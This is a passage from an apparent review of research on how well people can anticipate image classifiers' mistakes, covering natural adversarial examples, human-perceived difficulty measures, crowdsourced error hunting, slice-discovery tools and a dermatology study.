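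The observers agreed fairly well on how many categories a picture contained. They agreed much less on whether its presentation was odd, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models were less accurate on very odd pictures than on any other group in the table, but people would disagree about which pictures a warning such as "expect errors when the object looks odd" covers.

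*ImageNet-X (2023)* took the same approach to the whole validation set. It provides human annotations of features such as pose, size, color, lighting and whether something hides part of the object, and it shows which of these features go with models' mistakes. Testing whether people notice those features and draw the right conclusion would require an experiment like the one with pairs.

Much of the effect in the table may come from how ImageNet counts errors, rather than from clutter making photographs harder for networks to classify. For example, "desk" counts as a mistake on the desk photograph labeled "computer mouse". Removing images with known label errors doesn't solve this, because the mouse is in the photograph and the label is therefore correct.

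An observer who predicts that the network will misclassify a photograph of such a desk is correct under the experiment's rules, but may only have foreseen that the network would name a different object from the one in the label.

### Clear photographs that fool many models

Natural adversarial examples reduce this problem, because the people who collect them look for clear photographs of a single kind of object. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's classes, avoiding those that overlap, and downloaded photographs that users of websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist had tagged with the names of those classes. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often any one confusion, such as a Persian cat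 labeled as a lynx, could appear. Finally, graduate students selected clear pictures by hand.

For dragonflies, the process began with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks got wrong left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions cut these to 1,452. The students kept 80, although they could have kept hundreds more.

The finished collection has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a network not used to select them, classifies only about 2% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers correctly classify 90% or more of the usual ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their own students would classify about 90% of the collection correctly.

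Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, found that ordinary people could anticipate models' errors on these photographs, even though people can easily see what the photographs show. The paper's examples include a bird casting a shadow, which a machine might label "sundial", and a beach umbrella made of straw, which it might label "broom".

In Experiment 1, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They might have done this just by noticing that a photograph was unusual for its class, such as one of an umbrella made of straw.

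Experiments 2 to 4 therefore tested whether people could predict which wrong label a classifier would give a photograph. Someone can see that an umbrella looks unusual without knowing that the classifier will label it "broom". Participants could anticipate the wrong labels too, which Nartker and colleagues take as evidence that they were doing more than spotting unusual pictures.

These four experiments gave people a choice between two options. In Experiment 5, the photographs instead appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and people could still anticipate the misclassifications. The researchers suggest that ordinary people have an intuition for how hard a natural photograph is to classify, which could be useful in teams of people and machines.

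People can predict a wrong label more easily when they already know that the label will be wrong. Zhou and Firestone told people this in their earlier experiments on adversarial patterns, and asking how a machine will misclassify a picture also gives it away. A person who knows that "umbrella" is wrong can look for something else that is long, dry and bristly.

How far this can go depends on the cause of the error. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring kinds of mistake:

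- Some wrong labels resemble what is in the picture. A network may label thin radiating lines "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, or confuse a tricycle with a bicycle.
- Others come from things that often appeared together in the training pictures. Networks associate snow with shovels, wood with nails and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Leafy branches can suggest a white-headed capuchin monkey.
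- Some follow no pattern that a person could use. As an alligator swam through a video, one network's answer changed from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Someone who knows nothing about networks could anticipate a mistake based on resemblance. They could probably also guess the link between snow and shovels, but guessing the one between branches and capuchins requires some idea of what the training pictures contained. Nobody could reasonably predict that a model would label an alligator "fox squirrel". A study of which errors people foresee would give quite different results depending on how many errors of each kind it included.

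### From choosing between two pictures to flagging one

An overseer rarely knows in advance that the model has failed on exactly one of two pictures. Converting the 81.4% to d′ helps show what it would mean for single pictures.

In the bell-curve model behind d′, with both curves equally wide, a person doing the paired task picks whichever picture causes less doubt as the easier one. They are wrong only when the model's error happens to cause less doubt than its success. The difference between two doubts varies more than a single doubt does, by a factor of √2, so

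share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the inverse of z. Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 × z(81.4%) = 1.41 × 0.893 ≈ 1.26.

At a d′ of 1.26, how many errors a person catches and how many correct pictures they flag by mistake both depend on how readily they flag pictures. The table assumes 1,000 pictures and a model that is wrong on 5% of them. That is a reasonable rate for a good classifier, since *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* notes that the best models exceed 95% accuracy under improved labels.

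| False-alarm rate | Errors caught, out of 50 | Correct pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 19 | 36% |
| 10% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 30% | 38 | 285 | 12% |

When the person wrongly flags 10% of the pictures that the model classifies correctly, they catch about half of its errors, and about one in five of their flags is correct. Their predictions are 88% accurate, while someone who never predicted an error would be 95% accurate. The flags still help in choosing which pictures to check, because the 120 flagged pictures contain 25 errors, whereas 120 chosen at random would contain about six.

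At the same false-alarm rate, an observer like the weakest of the nine would catch about 16 of the 50 errors, and one like the strongest would catch about 34.

The conversion also helps reconcile the 81.4% with a seemingly worse result from Folke and colleagues. They found that people without explanations predicted only 26% of a classifier's errors on natural adversarial examples, but the same people wrongly expected an error on only about 3% of the pictures that the classifier got right. A person with a d′ of 1.26 and a false-alarm rate of 3% would catch about 27% of the errors, close to the observed 26%.

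The results match this closely partly by luck, since the two experiments used different pictures and one asked people to choose between labels. Even so, the match suggests that people can have a fair sense of which pictures a model is likely to get wrong and still predict few errors. When they see a pair, they know that the model got one picture wrong and only have to say which. To predict an error on a single clear photograph of an umbrella, they have to believe that the model is more likely to answer "broom" than "umbrella", which takes more than a vague doubt.

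### The pictures left out

The table above is optimistic because it treats all the model's errors as impossible images and all its successes as trivial ones. Real errors and successes also include images in between, none of which appeared in the pairs.

The 13 ResNet-18 variants were wrong on an average of 31.0% of the validation images. The impossible images account for 14.3 percentage points of that. The other 16.7 points, more than half of the errors, came from images in between, as did about 30% of the correct classifications.

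Images in between are hard to predict because a network's answers to them can depend on chance during training. Meding and colleagues recorded the basic network's answers after each pass through the training data. From one pass to the next, the network switched between right and wrong on an average of 12.4% of the validation images, or about 6,200. The last pass increased the number of correct answers by only 14. A person could not tell from looking at one of these images whether the finished network would classify it correctly.

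Different networks' errors on these images are also largely unrelated. When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images, κ between networks fell from around 0.7 to nearly zero in many cases. Someone who judges only by the picture has to make the same prediction for two networks, and that prediction can't be good for both if the networks' errors are unrelated. Removing the trivial and impossible images itself lowers κ, so the drop is somewhat exaggerated. If there were only two networks, they would disagree on every remaining image, but with 13 networks the effect should be much weaker.

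Bad labels do not seem to explain why these images are inconsistent. Meding and colleagues looked at an earlier check of ImageNet's labels and found disputed labels on about 9% of the images in between, almost the same share as in the whole validation set.

Leaving out the images between trivial and impossible could inflate the score. For a rough estimate, suppose those images give people an amount of doubt halfway between the other two kinds, whether or not the network gets them right. If each pair then contained a random error and a random success from one of the ResNet-18 variants, the expected score would be about 69% instead of 81%. In 1,000 pictures with the same mix of images and a 5% error rate, a person who wrongly flagged 10% of the pictures the network got right would catch about 14 of the 50 errors instead of 25, and only one flag in eight would be right. The halfway point is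 a guess, but any reasonable value would lower the score considerably.

The same objection applies to natural adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their filter keeps only the hardest examples and ignores those of intermediate difficulty. A photograph could not enter ImageNet-A if a ResNet-50 scored the wrong label only slightly above the right one, though a slightly different network would not make this kind of error.

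In Experiment 5, Nartker and colleagues showed photographs one at a time, which is much closer to an overseer's task, and found that people do not need a second picture for comparison. But the photographs were still ones that consistently fool many machines. People might do well with them and still have almost no idea which borderline pictures a particular model will get wrong.

Selecting clear pictures by hand probably has the opposite effect. Clutter and missing main objects were among the visible signs of difficulty in the Tübingen group's second experiment, and collectors of natural adversarial examples try to leave out such pictures. If people can still anticipate the errors, they must be using other signs, such as a misleading texture or shadow. The results of Folke and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of selection may roughly cancel out, since people who saw no explanations predicted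 ordinary errors about as rarely as errors on natural adversarial examples. But that comparison used only about 30 pictures of each kind.

### Models from before 2023

The models in both lines of work date from before 2023, and an image is "impossible" only for the models tried so far. All 13 ResNet-18 variants misclassified the same 14.3% of the validation images. A smaller share, 11.5%, were misclassified by at least 10 of the 11 more varied models, despite the looser criterion. Guo's 66 classifiers all failed on only 1,892 images, or 3.8%. The share falls partly because each added model is another chance to classify an image correctly, but more accurate models also reduce it.

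The images that remain are less useful for testing foresight, because most of those that Guo could assess have wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2019 that better network designs were a more promising way to improve accuracy on their photographs than existing methods of altering the training data. A newer network may correctly classify a straw umbrella that nearly every network got wrong then. If so, a person who still expects it to answer "broom" would be wrongly predicting an error.

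## From 2023: using human-perceived difficulty to predict errors

Researchers can also measure how hard people find each picture to recognise, then check whether models fail on the hard ones. The people in such a study don't have to form an opinion about networks, unlike the observers who picked out the photographs that networks get wrong. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, flashing photographs on a screen. The longer people needed to see a photograph before they could recognise it, the more often models got it wrong.

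*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), a simpler study, had found the same tendency, but also that networks make many of their errors on pictures that everyone recognises.

### Seven levels of difficulty

Sixty students each labeled 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, so six students labeled each picture. They could study the training pictures first and take as long as they liked. Ho-Phuoc then sorted each picture into one of seven levels by how many of the six students mislabeled it.

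| Level | People wrong, out of six | Pictures | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7,929 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1,247 | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 398 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 212 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 121 | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 64 | 17% |
| 7 | 6 | 29 | 0% |

People averaged 93.91% over all the pictures, and the best of five networks scored 96.96%. On level 1, that network scored 98.64%, just below people's 100%. LeNet, a small network designed to read handwriting, scored 80.86% overall, but it did better than people on every level above 3.

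The way the levels were built exaggerates this contrast. People necessarily scored 100% on level 1, because a picture went there only if all six got it right. Level 4 holds the pictures that three of the six got right, so people scored exactly 50% there, and LeNet beat them by getting just over half right. A new group of six would probably make a few mistakes on level 1 and recognise some of the pictures on level 7.

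Still, networks seem to correctly classify some pictures that confuse people. The hardest pictures mostly showed animals that people mixed up, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses, and few were blurred or noisy. Ho-Phuoc suggests that networks may get these right by matching them to similar pictures in the training set.

Level 1 is so large that even a low error rate there produces many errors. The table shows where the three best networks made their errors, calculated from their accuracies. "Cutout" is a training method that blanks out random patches of the pictures.

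| Network | All errors | Errors on level 1 | Error rate on level 1 | Error rate on levels 2 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 467 | 206 | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Residual network with cutout | 382 | 167 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Wide residual network with cutout | 304 | 108 | 1.4% | 9.5% |

The wide network was about seven times as likely to err on a picture that at least one of the six people got wrong as on one that all six got right. Flagging all 2,071 pictures that at least one person got wrong would catch 196 of the network's 304 errors, but fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The resulting d′ would be about 1.2, close to the 1.26 of the observers who compared pairs of photographs. This method requires six people's answers to every picture and the true labels.

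A picture can also become much harder for a network without becoming much harder for people. When Ho-Phuoc added random noise to the test pictures, the wide network's accuracy fell to 60.90%. One person who labeled 1,000 of the noisy pictures scored 90.10%. One person is a weak basis for comparison, but anyone who predicted the network's errors from their own difficulty with the pictures would have expected only a fraction of the roughly 3,900 it made.

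### Four ways to measure difficulty

The simplest alternative to counting people's errors is to ask them to rate how hard a picture is. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they asked seven raters whether they could match pairs of labels to the right pictures. A rating takes one quick judgement per person and needs no true label. But people use rating scales differently and find it hard to judge their own effort once they have recognised the object. They can also agree poorly, as observers did when judging how oddly ImageNet's photographs presented their objects.

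Comparisons avoid the problem of scales, because people only have to say which of two pictures is harder. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a score for each picture. If λᵢ and λⱼ are the scores of pictures i and j, the probability that someone picks i as the harder one is

P(i harder than j) = exp(λᵢ) ÷ (exp(λᵢ) + exp(λⱼ)).

Two pictures with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one picture's score is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. A program searches for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

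The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of pictures, and 900 pictures form 404,550 pairs. Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, limited the work by using only 2,700 pairs, with ten people making 540 comparisons each. Comparisons also show only which picture is harder, so one picture is marked as harder even when everyone recognises both at once. Huang and colleagues also named the object in their question, for example by asking which picture was harder to recognise as a brown bear, so people who would have mistaken the bear for a dog could not show it.

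Ho-Phuoc's measure, the share of people who err, does reveal such mistakes, but it needs a true label and several people per picture, and slips can distort it. If each person slipped on 2% of perfectly clear pictures, about 11% of those pictures would end up on level 2, which holds only 12% of the whole collection. Asking more people helps separate slips from real difficulty. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) used CIFAR-10 labels with 51 answers for each picture, or more than half a million in all.

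Adding more people doesn't solve the other problem, which is that most pictures are easy when viewing time is unlimited. All six people were right on 79% of Ho-Phuoc's pictures, so those pictures all count as equally easy under this measure. Limiting the viewing time separates them by difficulty. Minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers recognise the object, so it can distinguish a picture that people recognise at a glance from one that takes them a moment.

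This measure takes the most work of the four. Mayo and colleagues paid participants about $15,000 in total, or roughly $3 for each photograph they started with. The result for a single photograph is also uncertain, because only seven people viewed it at each exposure. A photograph that only 40% of people could recognise at a given exposure would pass the test at that exposure about 29% of the time.

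### How accuracy falls with viewing time

Mayo and colleagues used photographs of 50 kinds of household object, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, and cropped each to a square around the object. In all, 2,647 Mechanical Turk workers took part, and the analysis covers 4,771 photographs and 200,382 answers.

On each trial, a participant looked at a cross for half a second and then saw the photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern followed immediately to disrupt further processing of the image. The participant then took as much time as they wanted to pick one of the 50 object names, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

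The table gives three models' accuracy on photographs with four of the six minimum viewing times. ViT-L/16 is a large vision transformer, and this version of CLIP also uses one.

| Model | Photographs | 17 ms | 100 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 94% | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 80% | 63% | 45% | 27% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 99% | 97% | 85% | 81% |
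| ViT-L/16 | ObjectNet | 97% | 85% | 59% | 45% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 98% | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ObjectNet | 97% | 89% | 78% | 70% |

Most viewers recognised every photograph in the table given enough time. In a laboratory version with 12 people and 200 photographs, accuracy at 10 seconds was close to 100%. The errors in the last column are therefore mostly on pictures that people eventually get right, and counting human mistakes without a time limit would miss many of them. Measuring how long people need to recognise a picture identifies some of the model errors that seem unpredictable.

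The exact times are less reliable than the ranking. At 17 milliseconds, people online were twice as accurate as people in the laboratory. Mayo and colleagues think this is because many home monitors are so slow that they showed the image for about twice as long as intended. At 10 seconds, people online were about 10 percentage points less accurate, probably because they were more distracted.

The study also shows that standard test sets contain very few hard images. The researchers calculated that slightly under 90% of a model's score comes from images that are easy for people. ObjectNet has almost the same mix of easy and hard images as ImageNet, even though it shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual settings. Early results on 340 images from COCO, a collection of more complex scenes, also leaned toward easy images.

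A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on hard photographs. The shortage of hard photographs also limits how many errors people can find by checking only those. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% on 900 easy photographs and 35% on 100 hard ones, roughly the rates for ResNet-50 at the two ends of the ImageNet row. The model makes 45 errors on the easy photographs and 35 on the hard ones, so a person who checked every hard photograph and no easy ones would miss more than half of the errors.

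How hard a photograph is for people also doesn't capture what makes it unusual for a particular model. People found ObjectNet and ImageNet about equally hard, yet ResNet-50 had the same 20% error rate on ObjectNet photographs that people recognise in 17 milliseconds as on ImageNet photographs that take people 250 milliseconds. This may somewhat overstate the gap between the collections, because the researchers fine-tuned every model except CLIP and its close relatives on images from ImageNet's training and validation sets. The ImageNet photographs in the experiment came from the validation set, so any overlap would have raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy on them.

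Cropping each photograph to one object removed another source of error, since a network can mislabel a desk scene by naming the wrong object. Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers how hard an object is to recognise but not how hard it is to find among others.

They also looked for visible features that would explain the viewing times, using ImageNet-X's annotations of features such as pose and lighting. They found no correlation between the annotations and viewing times, although the annotations do correlate with models' mistakes. Hard photographs tended to be less typical of their class, but in too many different ways for the researchers to describe. So someone who wants to know which pictures are hard probably has to measure their difficulty or rely on their own experience of looking at them.

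### Pictures made to be easy, medium and hard

Huang and colleagues instead made pictures whose difficulty they chose in advance. They used 100 of ImageNet's classes and varied ten attributes, such as lighting, viewpoint and how much of the object is hidden. GPT-4, a language model, wrote descriptions at three levels of difficulty, and the image generator DALL-E 3 turned them into 36,000 pictures. An easy picture might show a whole golden retriever, while a hard one might show only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves.

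These intended levels correlated at 0.87 with the Bradley-Terry scores from people's comparisons. This shows that people agreed with the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard", but it does not measure how well human-perceived difficulty predicts a model's errors.

The figure has limits even as a measure of agreement. People compared pictures only within the same class and attribute, so nobody compared a half-hidden bear with a badly lit one. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, the comparisons cannot show how one group's scores compare with another's. People also never compared two pictures of the same level, so the study tested the three broad levels much more thoroughly than any finer ranking.

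The researchers tested the models separately, and the first three columns of figures below are averages across the models. The last column shows how often a model would get a set of three pictures in the expected order if its answers to the three were unrelated.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expected order if answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77% | 50% | 19% | 79% |
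| ViT-B/16 | 83% | 62% | 27% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88% | 81% | 39% | 83% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 73% | 50% | 20% | 77% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90% | 83% | 36% | 85% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 89% | 76% | 30% | 85% |

Huang and colleagues used 12,000 sets of three pictures, one easy, one medium and one hard. For each model, they counted the sets that fit the "expected order", meaning that the model never got a harder picture right and an easier one wrong. The lowest share among 12 models was about 84%, and they conclude that models learn in a structured, human-like way.

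Most of that result follows from the averages alone. If a model is right on shares E, M and H of the easy, medium and hard pictures, and its answers are unrelated, the share of sets in the expected order is

E × M + (1 − M) × (1 − H).

This gives 79% for ResNet-101 and about 85% for two of the CLIP models. The models therefore did only moderately better than they would have if failing on an easy image of a golden retriever were unrelated to failing on harder ones. Some of the remaining difference is probably because certain classes and attributes are hard for a model at every difficulty level.

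Accuracy at the same difficulty level also varied by attribute. Averaged over the six models, it was 58% on pictures that were "hard" because of the object's position, but 3% on those that were "hard" because of size, which often contained many tiny objects. For texture, accuracy was only 66% even on "easy" pictures. A person who knew that a picture was hard, but not what made it hard, would have little idea whether to expect an error.

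DALL-E 3 sometimes generated pictures that didn't match their descriptions. For example, it drew the wrong breed of dog, or put a festival tent beside a carousel that the tent was supposed to hide. The researchers removed some of these pictures by hand, but any that remain would wrongly count as classifier errors, or as hard pictures when they are easy.

### Predicting people's errors from a model

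Some studies do the reverse and use a model to predict which pictures people will find hard. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a "robust" ResNet-50, a network trained on pictures altered to fool it. The lower the network's raw score (before conversion to a percentage) for a picture's true label, the more often people mislabeled the picture.

They tested this with photographs of 16 kinds of animal, each shown for 17 milliseconds. The score predicted whether a person's answer would be right with an AUC of 0.72. If you draw one correct answer and one error at random, the picture that got the correct answer has the higher score 72% of the time. This is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.8, using the same conversion as for pairs of photographs. Even a perfect measure of difficulty would have an AUC below 1, because two people can give different answers for the same picture.

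The robust network's score did better than three earlier measures that Mayo and colleagues had tried, even when Talbot and colleagues combined all three. The measures were how late in training a network learned a picture, how many layers it needed to settle on an answer, and how small a change to the picture would alter that answer. Mayo and colleagues had used them together to sort photographs into short, medium and long viewing times. This sorting was correct 47.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among equal groups.

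People tended to need longer to see the photographs that the network learned later, but only among photographs the network got right.

Talbot and colleagues wanted to help people learn to recognise things such as moths and skin lesions by starting them on easier pictures. Their score suits that purpose but is little help in predicting a classifier's errors, because it requires the true label, and anyone who has the label can check the classifier's answer. The score from an ordinary ResNet-50 also predicted human errors much less well than the score from the robust one, so the classifier someone has to oversee may not be one that tracks human difficulty well.

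### Groups of pictures and single pictures

How well human difficulty accounts for a model's errors depends on whether we consider groups of pictures or single ones. It can account for much of the difference in error rates between groups. ResNet-50's error rate on ObjectNet rises from 20% on the photographs people recognise quickest to 73% on the slowest, and the wide network's rises sevenfold when one person out of six has made a mistake. An organisation that expects mostly hard pictures could use these figures to plan for far more errors than the standard tests suggest.

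The same relationship is weak for single pictures. Whether everyone got one of Ho-Phuoc's pictures right explains only about 4% of the variation in whether the best network did. Using all seven levels would raise this figure, but most of the pictures would still be at level 1 and so have the same score.

As with the rule about night photographs, a large difference between groups may not change the best prediction for any one picture. All three models in the viewing-time table were right on most of the ImageNet photographs that people needed to view longest, so success is still the best prediction for each model. On the ObjectNet photographs that people needed to view longest, an overseer should expect ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 to fail but CLIP to succeed. Two people who agree on how hard a photograph is could therefore correctly make opposite predictions if they were overseeing different models.

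None of these experiments asked people to predict a model's errors. They show how well someone could predict errors from accurate measurements of difficulty, which took between six and 51 answers per picture. A person relying only on their own impression of a picture has less information, although response time may help, since Mayo and colleagues noticed that quick answers were more often right than slow ones.

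### When the model's own confidence is the better signal

If an overseer can see a model's confidence, it has advantages over human mistakes as a predictor of errors. It takes no extra work to collect, is available for every picture, and reflects the particular model. It also varies among the pictures that everyone recognises, which human mistakes cannot rank. Ho-Phuoc's best network made more than a third of its errors on those pictures.

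None of these studies directly compared model confidence with human-perceived difficulty as predictors of errors. The closest evidence is from the 2017 question answering model, whose failures were predicted better by a program that saw the model's scores than by people who had received feedback. Those people were also using what they had learned about the model, so their sense of difficulty alone would probably have done worse.

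Classifiers' confidence also seems to reflect some of what makes a picture hard for people. In the study of generated pictures, six classifiers became less confident as the intended difficulty rose. For ordinary photographs, where most are easy and the model resembles the ones its developers tested, confidence is probably the better signal.

Human-perceived difficulty fails to predict errors when the model is confidently wrong. Meng and colleagues built a tool that finds pictures that are easy for people but that a network gets wrong. They used a VGG16 network that was right on about 90% of CIFAR-10's test pictures. It labeled an airplane seen side-on as a ship. It also labeled a truck whose cabin was out of view as a ship, and settled on that answer in its earliest layers, which the researchers take as a sign of high confidence. People label both pictures easily, so an overseer would get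 no warning from the model's confidence or from how hard the pictures seem.

Human difficulty is most likely to add useful information when people struggle with an image and the model does not. A confident label on an image that nobody can make out is worth checking, but it is often correct. Meng and colleagues found several such images that closely resembled training images, which is apparently how the network got them right. An overseer who predicted an error whenever they were confused would have raised a false alarm on each of them.

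## From 2023: what developers and clinicians can foresee

When a classifier is confidently wrong about a picture that everyone recognizes, an overseer can't anticipate the error from the classifier's confidence or from how the picture looks. Developers and clinicians might still expect errors that others miss, because developers know how models tend to go wrong and clinicians know medical images far better than other people do.

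In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed fifteen computer science students groups of pictures that a model had mostly got wrong and asked them to describe where else it would do badly. Of the descriptions that the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The evidence on clinicians is mostly indirect, because researchers usually ask them to diagnose images or check a model's output, and seldom to predict its errors.

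### Paying people to find confident mistakes

The search for confident mistakes began with text. In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, considered a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech. Suppose it catches 95% of hateful pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed.

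Attenberg and colleagues instead paid Mechanical Turk workers to look for pages that the classifier got wrong. A worker could earn up to 50 cents per page, with the most paid for confident errors. The hate speech classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% of pages that the researchers sampled evenly across its confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

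These percentages don't measure foresight, because workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page and could try one page after another, keeping those that worked. In the first version, workers had to submit pages without seeing the answer, so they had to predict the classifier's errors. The researchers report no success rate for that version, which they abandoned partly because workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded.

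A 2021 competition applied the idea to photographs. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes how eight people from academia and two from industry searched a huge collection for images that a classifier might get wrong. They submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs, with labels such as "bird" or "muffin". The researchers then ran six Google classifiers on the images and asked dozens of raters whether each label applied.

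The raters reached a clear verdict on 6,564 pairs. Of these, 27% fooled none of the six classifiers and 11% fooled all six. On average, a classifier was wrong on about 35% of the pairs. That is high, but nobody can say how much of it came from the participants' judgement without knowing the classifiers' error rate on random pairs with the same labels. The images also came from a collection already labeled by a machine, so participants may sometimes have spotted an existing mistake.

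For the other 38.5% of the pairs, raters couldn't agree whether the label applied, or said they were unsure. When the researchers asked whether a machine had labeled the image correctly, instead of whether the label was in the image, the verdict changed for more than a third of the pairs they tested both ways. People who look for pictures that will confuse a model evidently find many that confuse other people too.

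### Describing where a model fails

Developers often care more about groups of pictures than about single ones. If they know that a model misses stop signs in snow, they can collect more snowy photographs or delay using the model where it snows. "Slice discovery" programs automatically look for groups of pictures that a model tends to get wrong. They turn each picture into a list of numbers and group similar pictures, taking the model's errors into account. A person then has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common.

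Johnson and colleagues tested that last step with a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs. They ran two of these programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on pictures of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen model errors.

Each student saw up to 20 pictures from each of 12 groups, with red borders around the model's errors. For each group, the student described where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the pictures that matched the description. The researchers then looked for new pictures that fitted each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model detected the object at least 20 percentage points less often in the new pictures than in pictures of that object generally.

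| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Pictures that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups both had significantly more matching pictures than the groups of random errors, but only Domino's led to significantly more correct descriptions. Descriptions that matched more of the pictures were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two programs' groups.

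Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs select errors disproportionately. Suppose a model detects broccoli equally well on pizza and elsewhere. A program that gathers the model's failures might still show a student 15 photographs of pizza in which the model missed the broccoli, and leave out the many in which it detected it. The photographs would convincingly but wrongly suggest to the student that the model is worse at detecting broccoli on pizza.

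The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups the programs had found, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

A correct description may still predict errors on individual pictures poorly. If the model detects skis in 70% of photographs overall and in 50% of those that fit the description, someone who predicts an error on every matching photograph will be wrong half the time. It is also unclear how much the students learned from the errors they saw, because no group wrote descriptions without seeing any. Some correct answers may have come from general knowledge, such as that small or half-hidden objects are hard to detect.

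### Testing a hunch on new pictures

Johnson and colleagues' students couldn't test their ideas. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets people do so. The user describes a kind of picture, and the tool finds examples in a collection of five billion pictures and shows the model's output for each. After the user marks some outputs as failures, the tool looks for similar pictures and suggests new descriptions to try.

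Forty people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field looked for groups of failures in two sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a plain version that only searched for their own descriptions. With the full tool, 12 people found two or more groups on which a model often failed, but only one did so with the plain version. Although they knew how models work and could see each output, few could quickly think of several weaknesses in a strong model.

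Gao and colleagues then measured how often two classifiers failed on new pictures that fitted the descriptions. The pictures showed six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. Some of the AdaVision descriptions came from participants and others from one of the researchers.

| Pictures that fit | ViT-H/14 wrong | ResNet-50 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the object only | 1% | 16% |
| Captions generated for Domino's groups | 7–9% | 20–25% |
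| Descriptions found with AdaVision | 28% | 57% |

Domino did much worse here than in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that a program wrote the captions, and many were nonsensical before the researchers removed the worst. Gao and colleagues add that accurate models make few errors, so a program that groups those errors may put unrelated ones together.

The AdaVision descriptions identified real weaknesses, which also appeared in a classifier that nobody had used to find them. But the larger model, ViT-H/14, still classified 72% of the matching pictures correctly. Someone predicting the result for each picture should have expected ViT-H/14 to be right and the ResNet-50 to be wrong.

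More recent work on these tools has added little evidence about foresight. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four practitioners who compared a new tool with an older one preferred the new one, but the study did not measure whether their conclusions about the model were correct. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that statistical analysis alone may miss a weakness if the test pictures contain too few examples of it, and suggests that these tools will probably need to work more closely with human reasoning.

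None of these experiments compared developers with people who know nothing about machine learning. The experiments show that people with some training can find a model's weaknesses when they can see its errors, but not how much their training helped. The participants also hadn't built the models they studied, and a developer who knows what was in the training pictures might do better.

### Skin photographs that five networks got wrong

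Clinicians are experts on the images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, all five networks misclassified the same 823 photographs of skin lesions. The researchers showed 190 of these to six dermatologists, along with 80 photographs that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists, who each had more than 20 years of experience, gave their own diagnoses without seeing the networks' answers.

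*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that the dermatologists' majority diagnosis was right on 29.6% of the hard photographs and 66.2% of the others. These figures exclude poor-quality images and cases without a majority. The dermatologists recognized 53% of melanomas in the hard photographs and 90% in the others, and they agreed less with one another on the hard ones.

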